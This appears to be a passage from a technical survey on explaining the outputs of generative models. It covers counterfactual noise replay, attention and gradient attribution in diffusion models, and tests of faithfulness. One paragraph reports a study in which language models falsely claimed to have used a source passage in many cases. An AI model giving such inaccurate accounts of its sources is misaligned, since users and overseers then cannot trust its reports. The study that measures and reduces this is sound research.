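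Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, record the state of the random number generator at every token so that they can replay the noise. Reusing the initial seed isn't enough if generation restarts in the middle of a text, because the first token's noise would then be applied to a later token. In one example, they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence of a story and had Llama 3 8B rewrite the rest. With the same noise, the next sentence was identical, but the story ended with reunited lovers instead of a vanishing treasure. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few tokens.

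Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent people with an age, a sex, an occupation, an income and other attributes. The men and women had the same median income. But when the researchers changed each person's sex and reused the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing medians would have missed this. They found both a direct and a total effect of sex on income, and the total effect varied more from person to person.

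If nobody recorded the noise, one can still infer which values would have produced the observed text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, draw noise at random from those values and replay it. Different draws can give different alternative texts, so the answer is again a distribution. They used this method to study changes to a model rather than to a prompt. After an edit meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, they regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used inferred noise to rewrite student work for a different target score while keeping it similar to the original.

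Shared noise would also help with Shapley values. If removing a feature leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged, replaying the noise reproduces the same output, so the feature scores exactly 0. With the noise fixed, each set of features has a single payoff, so the scores sum to the difference between the payoff with all the features and the payoff with none. Averaging the scores over many draws of the noise preserves both properties and estimates the Shapley values of the expected payoffs. *llmSHAP* does not include this variant, which requires control over the sampler. Shared noise would help less with features that change the probabilities slightly, because one different token can change the rest of the text.

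### Why the probabilities don't settle the answer

The answer for a single run depends on how the sampler turns noise into a token. A sampler can draw one number between 0 and 1 instead of using Gumbel noise. It divides that range into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the number.

Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C change from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the original output was B. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, then B's segment moves from 0.2–0.6 to 0.4–0.8, and half of the runs that gave B switch to A. If B comes first, its segment stays at 0–0.4 and none of those runs switch. With Gumbel noise, one in six of them switches. All three samplers have the same output probabilities before and after the change, so no number of outputs would be enough to tell them apart. Oberst and Sontag made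 the general argument in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), also by reordering the outcomes.

They favor Gumbel noise because it guarantees counterfactual stability: the output can switch to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one. If A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and B's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that gave A will still give A. But stability doesn't determine the answer either, since all three samplers satisfy it in the example above.

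Ravfogel and colleagues also justify the Gumbel distribution with an argument from the theory of human choice. If a sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to every logit and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. The argument applies only to samplers that add noise to the logits.

People who run the model themselves can avoid the problem by generating the text with a Gumbel sampler, which doesn't change the output probabilities. Their answer then follows from the sampler they actually used. Anyone explaining text from a commercial service whose sampler is unknown has to assume one. Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is no longer guaranteed when a sampler excludes unlikely tokens before drawing, as many do. In their tests with 2,000 questions, replayed noise still produced texts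 closer to the original than fresh noise did.

None of this affects the expected payoffs, which depend only on the output probabilities.

### Comparing distributions of answers

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares distributions of answers directly, using only text from the model. The method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a word in the prompt with a near-synonym and samples a set of answers to each version (40 per set in the example code). It converts the answers to embeddings and computes the energy distance between the two sets, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the sum of the average distances within each set.

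If the distance between two essay grades is their absolute difference, the average distance is 2 between the two sets of grades, 0 within the set of 3s, and 2 within the set of 1s and 5s. The energy distance is 2 · 2 − 0 − 2 = 2, so it detects a change that leaves the average grade the same. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, however, it is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a change, and the scores of different words don't add up to a total change.

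Even a word with no effect gets a score slightly above 0 on average, because the calculation counts each answer's zero distance from itself. The method therefore needs a significance test, which repeatedly splits all the answers into two random groups and counts how often the distance between them is at least as large as the distance between the original groups.

In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but their test can miss real effects. Forty answers may be too few to detect a moderate effect, and averaging the p-values over several synonyms can hide a strong effect of one of them. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.37. Using synonyms also tests whether the choice of word matters, rather than the fact it conveys. If replacing "edema" with "swelling"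 makes no difference, the model may still rely heavily on the fact that the patient's legs are swollen.

Rauba and colleagues compared the word rankings of seven models. The correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a difference in what the models are sensitive to, but rankings of very small effects would also disagree by chance. Running the analysis twice on the same model would show how much agreement to expect.

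### Does greedy decoding solve the problem?

Under greedy decoding, each set of features has one payoff, so Shapley values are complete and an irrelevant feature gets 0. Greedy decoding is a good solution if the application itself uses it.

If an application samples its output, an explanation based on greedy decoding explains a different output from the one users see. In the example with A and B, greedy decoding always switches from A to B when the probabilities change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7), whereas half of the sampled runs that gave A would have kept it. In the earlier example with "golf" and "guitar", greedy decoding shows no effect because the most probable token stays the same, although users would see the other tokens more often. Switching the application to greedy decoding would remove the mismatch, but Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse when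 they choose tokens deterministically.

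## How does the mismatch appear in diffusion models?

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. To train the model, researchers add noise to real pictures, in amounts ranging from a faint speckle to complete static, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Text-to-image models also receive each picture's caption, which helps them work out what lies under the noise.

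Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, studied Stable Diffusion 2.0, which generates a picture as follows:

1. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into embeddings.
2. The program draws random noise in the shape of a compressed picture.
3. The network reads this noisy state and the prompt, and predicts the noise.
4. The program removes part of the predicted noise, which gives the next state. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, 30 times in these experiments.
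5. A decoder expands the last state into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

At step 3 the network usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. A number w, the guidance strength, exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

If the model predicts 0.2 for one value without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the common setting w = 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 · 0.1 = 0.95. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step. When a sampler doesn't, the prompt, the starting noise and w fully determine the picture.

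The picture consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and none of them corresponds to a classifier's cat logit.

### What could get a score, and for what?

The words of the prompt are the obvious features to score, but the starting noise also shapes the picture, and changing it gives a different picture for the same prompt. The noise is hard to score because no value represents its absence. Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures have 16,384 values, and random noise of that size almost always has a length close to 128. An all-zero start, which has length zero, is therefore unlike any start the model normally gets.

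Guidance strength w and the prompt interact like the two features in 2·x₁·x₂. The prompt has no effect when w = 0, and w has no effect when the prompt is empty, because the conditional and unconditional predictions are then the same. Leave-one-out therefore credits the full joint effect to each of them, counting it twice.

A diffusion model's intermediate states play the same role as a language model's generated prefix. When the prompt asks for a cat, the cat is already visible in the state before the last denoising step. If that state can receive credit, it may therefore receive nearly all of it, leaving the word "cat" with credit only for what it adds in the last step.

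The number to explain is just as open.

| Scalar target | What it requires | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of a region | a choice of region | a cat that has moved elsewhere |
| Similarity to the original picture | a distance between pictures | whether the cat or the background changed |
| A separate classifier's score for "cat" | a second model | everything except the cat |
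| Estimated likelihood of the original picture | many noisy copies of it | other good pictures of a cat |

With the third target, the explanation covers both the diffusion model and the classifier. If the classifier has learned to associate sofas with cats, the word "sofa" gets credit for a cat even when the picture contains no cat.

### Why is there no ready-made log-probability?

A text from an autoregressive model contains every token the model chose, so multiplying the probabilities of those choices gives the probability of the text. A finished picture from a diffusion model doesn't show the noise and intermediate states it came from. Many sequences of these states can lead to the same picture, and its exact probability density would have to combine them all. The network only predicts noise, so it never computes that density.

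Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, estimate it from the prediction errors. For a perfect denoiser,

−log p(x | y) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα + constant,

where x is the picture, y the prompt, x_α the picture with noise at level α, ε the noise added and ε̂ the predicted noise. A picture is more probable under a prompt if the prompt makes it easier to denoise. When one compares two prompts the constant cancels, so the support that a word gives to a picture is the reduction in error it brings, added up over all noise levels. This is re-scoring, since the picture stays the same.

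The result is still an estimate, because it uses a limited number of noisy copies and a trained network isn't a perfect denoiser. Kong and colleagues point out that the errors with and without the word enter the formula with opposite signs, so nobody can say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The estimate also applies to the compressed picture, not the pixels.

The estimate carries useful information. In a test of picking the right caption from versions with the words rearranged, it gave the correct caption in 69.1% of cases involving relations such as "sitting on", compared with 50.0% for an earlier method that used the denoising error directly.

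The squared error is a sum over the values of the picture, so it also splits into a map of where a word matters. Suppose the true noise at one place is 1.0, and the network predicts 0.6 without the word and 0.9 with it. The word reduces the squared error from 0.16 to 0.01. Kong and colleagues prefer to map the squared difference between the two predictions, here 0.09, because it varies less from sample to sample. But this difference is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word made the prediction better or worse. If the word had moved the prediction from 0.6 to 0.2, the error would have risen to 0.64, and the map would still show 0.16.

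### Cross-attention maps

The most popular approach avoids choosing a scalar target. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, every location in the picture gives each prompt token a weight, and the weights at a location add up to 1. Tang, Liu and colleagues proposed DAAM, which enlarges these weights to the size of the picture and adds them up:

D_k(location) = sum of the weights of word k over all steps, layers and attention heads

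All the weights come from the run that generated the picture, so the map needs no extra runs. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", the method gives separate heatmaps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking".

To check the maps, the researchers outlined the objects in 100 generated pictures by hand. They then turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the locations above 40% of its maximum. They measured overlap as the area the two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one covers. For common objects, the average overlap was 64.8%, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture and 84.0% for the best of the models trained to outline such objects.

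They also asked people to rate how well the maps reflected words of all kinds. Average ratings for the word types they kept ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5. But they dropped any word and picture that even one of the three raters found too abstract to judge, which left only six of the 14 word types with enough ratings. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the maps reflect words such as "the" or "of".

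### A map over the output

A DAAM heatmap looks like the saliency map of an image classifier, but the classifier's map lies over its input and the DAAM map lies over the model's output. Take the prompt "a cat by a rainy window", and suppose we knew how much each word affects each part of the picture:

| Part of the picture | "cat" | "rainy" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Window | 0.1 | 0.6 |

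A classical method explains one output number by all the inputs, which corresponds to a row of the table. In the animal's row, "cat" matters more than "rainy". A cross-attention map corresponds to a column, because it shows where in the picture the model attended to one word. Explaining why the animal looks wet requires the animal's row, since the "rainy" column alone doesn't show how "rainy" compares with "cat".

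Comparing two heatmaps by eye doesn't fill the gap either, because Tang, Liu and colleagues scale each displayed map separately. They mention a comma whose map is visible even though its weights are small.

### Does finding the object show that the word caused it?

A word's effect on the picture depends on more than its attention weight. The network multiplies the weight by a vector that depends on the word, and that vector determines what the word adds. Tang, Liu and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and "wooden" while holding all the cross-attention weights at their original values. The shed turned grey and then wooden along with the shovel. The attention maps were the same for all three pictures, so they can't account for the differences.

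Words with similar embeddings also tend to get similar cross-attention maps, whether or not they belong together in the sentence, according to *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024). For prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", Tang, Liu and colleagues found that the maps of two related objects overlapped by 46.7%, compared with 22.9% for unrelated objects. The model drew both objects for 52% of the related pairs and 61% of the unrelated pairs. Overlap can thus be a useful warning that the model has mixed up two objects.

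ConceptAttention makes the difference between location and influence especially clear. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, work with the image model Flux, where picture and prompt attend to each other. They add extra tokens for concepts such as "cat" or "sky". These tokens read the picture, but the picture and the prompt ignore them. The method then compares the attention layers' outputs for each concept with those for each patch of the picture. It outlines objects better than the older maps, as the average overlaps show:

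| Method | Single objects (ImageNet) | Single objects (PascalVOC) | Several objects (PascalVOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, on Stable Diffusion XL | 65% | 56% | 11% |
| Cross-attention of Flux | 60% | 55% | 27% |
| ConceptAttention, on Flux | 71% | 76% | 51% |

By design, an added concept has no effect on the picture. Flux also hadn't generated the test pictures, which were real photographs to which Helbling and colleagues had added noise. A method can therefore score best at outlining objects without explaining why a model drew anything. OVAM, which *BiasMap* (2025) uses to study social biases, also produces maps for concepts that aren't in the prompt. These maps help locate where a picture shows a profession, for example, but a word that isn't in the prompt can't have caused the picture.

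Kong and colleagues compared attention maps with their error-based maps. Attention was slightly better at outlining objects, with an overlap of 34.5% against 32.3%, and combining the two raised the overlap to 42.5%. They then left single words out of the prompt and measured how much the picture changed. The error-based score predicted the overall change much better than attention did. In one picture of a woman in a hospital, leaving out "bed" changed nothing because the rest of the prompt already implied a bed. The error-based score for "bed" was low, but an attention map can highlight an object even when removing its word has no effect.

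The timing of the attention matters too. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that, in a four-step version of FLUX.1, switching off the internal text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while switching them off during the last two never removed it. This fits the observation in *Diffusion Probe* (2026) that early steps set the layout and later ones refine details. DAAM nevertheless adds up attention from all steps, and Tang, Liu and colleagues found that all of them help to outline objects. Attention from late steps can show where the cat is even though the prompt no longer affects whether one appears.

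### Changing the prompt and generating again

The omission test suggests a more direct approach, changing the prompt and seeing how the picture changes. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, does this for models that edit a picture according to an instruction. Like LIME, the method, gSMILE, makes altered versions of the input, in this case the instruction. It generates an edited picture from each version and compares it with the one produced by the original instruction. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into another. gSMILE then applies LIME's weighted linear fit to these distances to get the scores.

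Given altered versions of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the editing model Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snowy scenes when the version contained "snowing" and scenes without snow when it didn't. These pictures are themselves good evidence of the word's influence. The regression is more useful for ranking many words at once, but it needs a lot of computing. Using 60 altered instructions at 30 steps each, with two noise predictions per step, would take 3,600 runs of the network.

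Both runs should start from the same noise. Otherwise, as with sampled text, a random difference can look like an effect of the missing word. Even with the same noise, the change may not stay local. Tang, Liu and colleagues gave up on perturbation because minor changes to the prompt produced very different pictures in their pilot experiments. Kong and colleagues had more success by working backwards from a real photograph to the noise that would produce it, then generating the picture again with a changed prompt, which usually preserved most of the detail. Sometimes, though, a small change to the prompt altered the whole picture, and in those cases neither attention nor the error-based map predicted well which pixels would change.

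### Gradients through the whole chain

Choosing a token cuts off the gradient in a language model, but each round of image diffusion is a smooth calculation. If one round turns the state z_t into z_{t−1} = g_t(z_t, x), where x is the prompt, the chain rule gives

dz₀/dx = Σ_t ∂z₀/∂z_{t−1} · ∂g_t/∂x.

Each term in the gradient is the prompt's influence in one denoising round, including the effects of that influence on later rounds. With the starting noise fixed, the gradient therefore measures the prompt's total effect, at least for tiny changes to the prompt's embeddings.

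Tang, Liu and colleagues rejected gradients as too computationally intensive, because every pixel would need a backward pass through all the steps. For 262,144 pixels and 30 steps, that makes almost 8 million passes through the network. That many are needed only if each pixel is explained separately. With one scalar target, such as a classifier's score for "cat", a single backward pass through the 30 steps gives the gradient for all the words, although the program still has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step.

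Differentiation can also run forward, from the prompt to the image. If each word's embedding is multiplied by a scaling factor, one forward pass through the denoising chain can compute how the whole image changes with one word's factor, so ten words need ten passes. Each pass produces a map over the image, as DAAM does, but this map measures the effect of scaling the word's embedding.

Integrated Gradients repeats the gradient computation at each point on its path. For classifiers, 20 to 300 computations were enough. Repeating a 30-round denoising process that many times takes 600 to 9,000 rounds.

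### A text that appears in no fixed order

Some language models also generate by diffusion. The masked kind starts with an answer made entirely of placeholders, called mask tokens, and fills in some of them at each step. It can fill them in any order and read the text on both sides of a gap. Nguyen uses the prompt "The capital of France is" to distinguish three settings:

| Setting | Question | Scalar target | Eligible features |
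|---|---|---|---|
| State-level | What explains this half-finished text? | log p(this state given the prompt and earlier states) | prompt and earlier states |
| Denoising-stage | Which stage settled on Paris rather than another capital? | fall in log p(answer given prompt) when a stage is disturbed | stages |
| Prompt-to-output | Which prompt words explain "Paris"? | log p(answer given prompt) | prompt |

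Suppose the answer is "Paris on the Seine" and the model fills in "Seine" before "Paris". In the state-level setting, "Seine" can get credit for "Paris" even though it appears later in the answer, which can't happen in an autoregressive model. In the prompt-to-output setting, "Seine" gets no score, and its influence counts towards prompt words such as "France". The intermediate states can change even though the answer stays fixed, so a full calculation has to account for the whole process.

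In the denoising-stage setting, attribution scores stages instead of words. To test a stage, one disturbs it, for example by changing its noise, and runs the process to the end. Nguyen notes that the answer's score doesn't split naturally into a sum over stages, whereas the log-probability of autoregressive text splits into a sum over tokens.

A diffusion model can reach the same answer by filling in words in different orders, so the log-probabilities of the steps in one order don't necessarily add up to the log-probability of the answer. Suppose the answer is "Paris on the Seine", "on the" is already in place, and the model is equally likely to fill in either remaining word first. If "Paris" comes first, the two steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. If "Seine" comes first, they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.57. The probability of the answer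 is the average of these two products, 0.645, and its log is −0.44. The logs of the steps in the first order add up to −0.33, which is the log-probability of the answer given that order.

One stage can also compensate for a disturbance to another. Suppose disturbing either of two early stages lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.85, because the other stage still leads to that answer, while disturbing both lowers it to 0.30. In log-probability, the separate effects are 0.06 each and the joint effect is 1.10. Shapley values would give each stage 0.55, but with 64 stages one could only estimate them from a sample of stage combinations.

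### Integrated Gradients at every step

Masked diffusion makes it easier to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token, which the model learns during training to treat as missing information. An autoregressive model has no comparable token. The paper overstates the advantage when it describes the whole path from baseline to input as states the model was trained on, since masked training uses the mask token and real words but not the blends between them.

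Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply the method separately at each layer and step. They hold the half-finished text fixed and move the network's internal values from those for a masked prompt to those for the real one. The scores are complete for a single layer and step, but the sum includes positions in the answer, because some of the prompt's information has moved there after the first layers. So the prompt tokens' scores alone may not add up to the prompt's effect.

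Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on a model with 355 million parameters. In one task, the model had to choose between two options by following a chain of facts mixed with irrelevant ones. The scores concentrated on the right chain far more than chance would predict, and to almost the same degree in the 286 correct answers as in the 69 wrong ones. They conclude that the errors come from how the model used the facts. They also say that such results are hypotheses that should be checked by intervening on the model.

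In another task, the model judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was right for 90.8% of the pairs with the same meaning but only 36.4% of the pairs with different meanings, because it said yes too often. Yes and no answers drew on the prompt at similar depths in the network, both centred just above layer 7 of 24.

Comparing scores between steps needs care in this second task because the target is based on the probability of the answer tokens filled in so far. At 22.3% of the steps, mostly early ones, there was nothing to explain yet. The target changes as more tokens appear, so a prompt word's score can rise even if its influence on a particular answer token stays the same. In the chains-of-facts task, Aswal and Hudelot avoided this problem by scoring the same two complete answers at every step.

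## How can an explanation of a generated output be tested?

An explanation is faithful if its scores match what the model does when the scored features change, so most tests change the features and run the model again. These tests are simple for a classifier, but for generated text the tester has to make several choices that can reverse the result.

### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 that the review "A truly wonderful film" is positive. A deletion test removes the words from highest attribution score to lowest and records the probability after each removal. The table compares one ranking of the words with its reverse.

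| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "truly", "film", "A" | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "A", "film", "truly", "wonderful" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The average stands for the area under the curve. Lower is better, because removing the words that matter should damage the prediction early.

An insertion test starts with an empty review and adds the words back, highest score first, so a higher average is better. Insertion and deletion tests can disagree when the input contains repeated information. If a document states a date twice, deleting one statement doesn't change the answer, but inserting one is enough to restore it.

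Nguyen's rule for generated text is that these tests should change only the features eligible for a score, keep fixed whatever the explanation held fixed, and measure the same number that the explanation divided among the features. If an explanation of "noir" gives scores only to words in the prompt "The dog is black", the test may delete "black" but not the generated word "est".

### Re-scoring or regenerating

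For a whole text, Nguyen's rule means re-scoring the original output. An explanation can pass that test but fail one in which the model writes a new text. In the earlier example, the model answered the prompt "Describe a loyal pet in two words" with "Dogs run". Suppose that deleting "Describe" slightly lowers the probability of "run" after "Dogs" but doesn't affect the choice of the first word. A method that explains "run" with "Dogs" held fixed will rank "Describe" above "loyal".

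| Word deleted | Probability of "run" after "Dogs" | Chance that a new text has "run" as its second word |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| "Describe" | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| "loyal" | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The ranking passes the re-scoring test, since deleting "Describe" lowers the probability and deleting "loyal" doesn't, but it fails under regeneration, where "loyal" matters far more. By Nguyen's rule, this failure doesn't count against the method, because regeneration measures something different. But someone who uses the explanation to decide which word to edit will edit the wrong one, and the re-scoring test won't reveal the mistake.

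Regeneration has weaknesses too. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test in which the model writes once from only the selected sentences and once without them. The explanation is rated by how much more of the original statement survives in the first output than in the second. The paper notes that models can write plausible text from memory. If a document gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the model may write "Ulm" with or without that sentence, so an explanation that correctly points to the sentence the model copied would fail the test.

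*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses regeneration to test models' claims about their sources. The model answers a question with and without a passage, which shows whether the passage influenced the answer. The questions are multiple-choice, so nobody has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Before counterfactual training, a model claimed to have used the passage in 98% of the cases where it was influential, but also in 65% of those where it wasn't. Training reduced the rate of false claims to between 21% and 38%, while the rate of correct claims fell only to between 86% and 92%. The test labels a passage as influential or not using a single answer without it, so if the model samples its answers, some labels will be wrong by chance.

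### What replaces the missing words?

Deletion tests, like attribution methods that remove features, can give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of altered sentences that were out of distribution when the program replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the first row, three editing models.

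| What replaced the important words | Gemma-2b, fine-tuned on the task | Gemma-2b, general instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Words from an editing model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Nothing | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A token for "unknown word" | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| A mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| The original words, with attention to them switched off | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

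The replacement hardly matters for the fine-tuned model, which works as a classifier. But for the general version, which is closer to the models people use to write text, a test with mask tokens almost always runs on unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. By this standard, most deletion tests on ordinary language models are invalid, regardless of their results.

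Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own test keeps the text natural:

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the model's chosen label over the second most likely one.
2. The program masks the top 10% of the tokens.
3. An editing model fills the gaps with words that fit the other label, for example "dreadful" in place of "wonderful".
4. If the prediction doesn't switch, the program masks another 10% and tries again, up to a limit of 50%.

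The best method is the one that requires changing the fewest tokens. For the fine-tuned model and one of the three editors, ranking tokens by the size of the gradient required changing 33.5% of them on average, compared with 35.5% for occlusion, 45.7% for Integrated Gradients and 44.6% for a random ranking. For the general version of the model, the best method on the same sentences was occlusion, at 40.8% compared with 44.8% for random, and on news articles no method consistently beat random.

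The Integrated Gradients result is weak evidence against the method because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, well below the usual 20 to 300. More reassuringly, the three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly, while the other kinds of replacement gave conflicting rankings for the general version. But all three editors learned the task the same way, so they could share a bias.

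Using natural text also changes what the test measures. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" reverses the information instead of removing it, so the test finds words that can switch the label, which may not be the words whose removal matters most. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and left translation and question answering, which have no label to switch, for future work.

### Tests that favour some methods

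A deletion test first removes the top-ranked feature and measures how much a score drops. Leave-one-out computes this drop for each feature, so if it uses the same score and the same replacement as the test, no other method can do better at the first step. This holds even if the score is a poor choice for the question.

The scalarizer comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed this advantage, since the ranking built on the number used for measurement usually came first. They also compared their C-LIME method with PartitionSHAP, using log-probability as both the explained and the measured number. The score is the area under the drop, so higher is better. C-LIME scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP 10.7 on news summaries by DistilBART, but the scores were closer on answers by Flan-T5-Large, at 61.2 and 59.4. C-LIME could also beat PartitionSHAP in a log-probability test when C-LIME's scores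 were built on BERTScore. This result is more convincing, because only PartitionSHAP's scores were built on the number used for measurement.

An attribution method and the test that evaluates it can also use the same replacement for removed text. In the deletion tests of CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens, and two of the five attribution methods they started from use the same replacement to compute their scores.

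Another kind of unfairness affects tests that remove words at random. Zhao and Shan use two such faithfulness measures to compare ReAGent with older methods. One keeps each token's embedding with probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero, and the other removes it with that probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. Suppose two methods rank four words identically, one with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one, so the first looks better at finding words that are sufficient for the prediction.

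They fix this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the average equal to a chosen value. Squaring the first method's scores, for example, lowers their average from 0.75 to 0.575. Under the corrected tests, Huang and Chan's own gradient method did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method dominated when the test kept them. The problem they describe may also have affected the rankings in Zhao and Shan's comparison.

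Huang and Chan also propose a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original run. Normally, removing words changes the attention weights, so the change in output reflects both the missing words and the new weights. Fixing the weights isolates the effect of the missing words. The ordinary test is still needed to show what the model would do without those words, because the model recomputes its attention weights in a real run.

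### Do the scores add up?

An explanation can be checked for completeness without deletions by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the target. Nguyen did this for Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router chooses a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token and weights their results.

A function with one feature shows why abrupt switches between experts along the path are a problem:

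h(x) = x below x = ½, and x + 1 from there on

Suppose a model's output rises by 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, and half of that rise is a sudden jump. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients returns a score of 1 and misses half of the change. Using more integration steps doesn't help, because the gradient doesn't measure the jump.

Nguyen measured the unexplained part as a share of the total change in the output tokens' logits, over 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every step, the median share was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The share can exceed 100% because a coarse sum can overshoot the total change by more than the change itself. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every point on the path used the experts chosen for the real input. The unexplained share fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Freezing lowered it on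 all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200 steps. A programming mistake is unlikely to have caused the unexplained part, because the program's error was below 0.001% on a linear model, where the scores should be exact.

Freezing the routing also changes what the scores explain. If h always uses the second formula, it rises only from 1 to 2, and a score of 1 is complete. But no feature gets credit for the part of the original increase that came from the jump. Frozen scores for a language model similarly leave out any influence a word has by changing which experts run.

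Nguyen ran the same check on Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. The model sets the order in which it fills in tokens during generation, and the attribution replays that order. In the base version, the unexplained share fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. In a version trained to follow instructions, it reached 13% with 2,048 steps, after small rises along the way.

These figures don't show which model is easier to explain, because the two differ in architecture, size and training data, and Nguyen stopped the diffusion runs before the curve had levelled off. Only the shapes of the error curves are comparable. The diffusion model's error mostly shrinks with more steps, while the recomputed error on OLMoE jumps up and down. Because the models differ in so many other ways, even this difference can't be attributed to how they generate text.

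The failure on OLMoE comes from the model's discrete routing, because Integrated Gradients is complete only for functions that are smooth enough. The same failure would occur in a single prediction, or in an image classifier with experts. Generating text adds further discrete choices, such as the selection of each token, but this attribution held them fixed.

### Incomplete scores, useful rankings

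The rankings from these scores still beat random ones for 91% of the output tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Nguyen removed or restored up to 12 tokens and compared the results with five random orders. The correlation between the completeness error and the advantage over random was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. A larger error in the sum therefore goes with a slightly worse ranking, but predicts it poorly.

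An attribution method that returned exactly half of every correct score would leave half of the change unaccounted for but still rank the words perfectly. A method could also be complete while assigning the whole change to an irrelevant word. Completeness therefore matters for reading the scores as shares of the change, but not for finding the five most important words. Nguyen concludes that judging the rankings by completeness would reject useful ones.

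Beating a random order is an easy test for a ranking to pass. Comparing Integrated Gradients with a simple rule, such as ranking the most recent words first, would better show whether the method adds anything.

### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build inputs for which people know in advance which parts matter. LongRA, one of the datasets that Zhao and Shan used, contains prompts such as a story about a flight to Japan that ends with "I was staying in the capital". The expected continuation is "Tokyo". The story also contains a distractor, a bracketed sentence about a nightmare, which contributes nothing to the answer, so an explanation should assign it little importance. The dataset includes only prompts for which the model makes the same prediction with and without the distractor.

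The filter helps, but the probability can change even when the prediction doesn't. If the sentence about the nightmare lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.8 to 0.5, the prediction stays the same, but a faithful method should still give the sentence a negative score. The test would count that score against the method.

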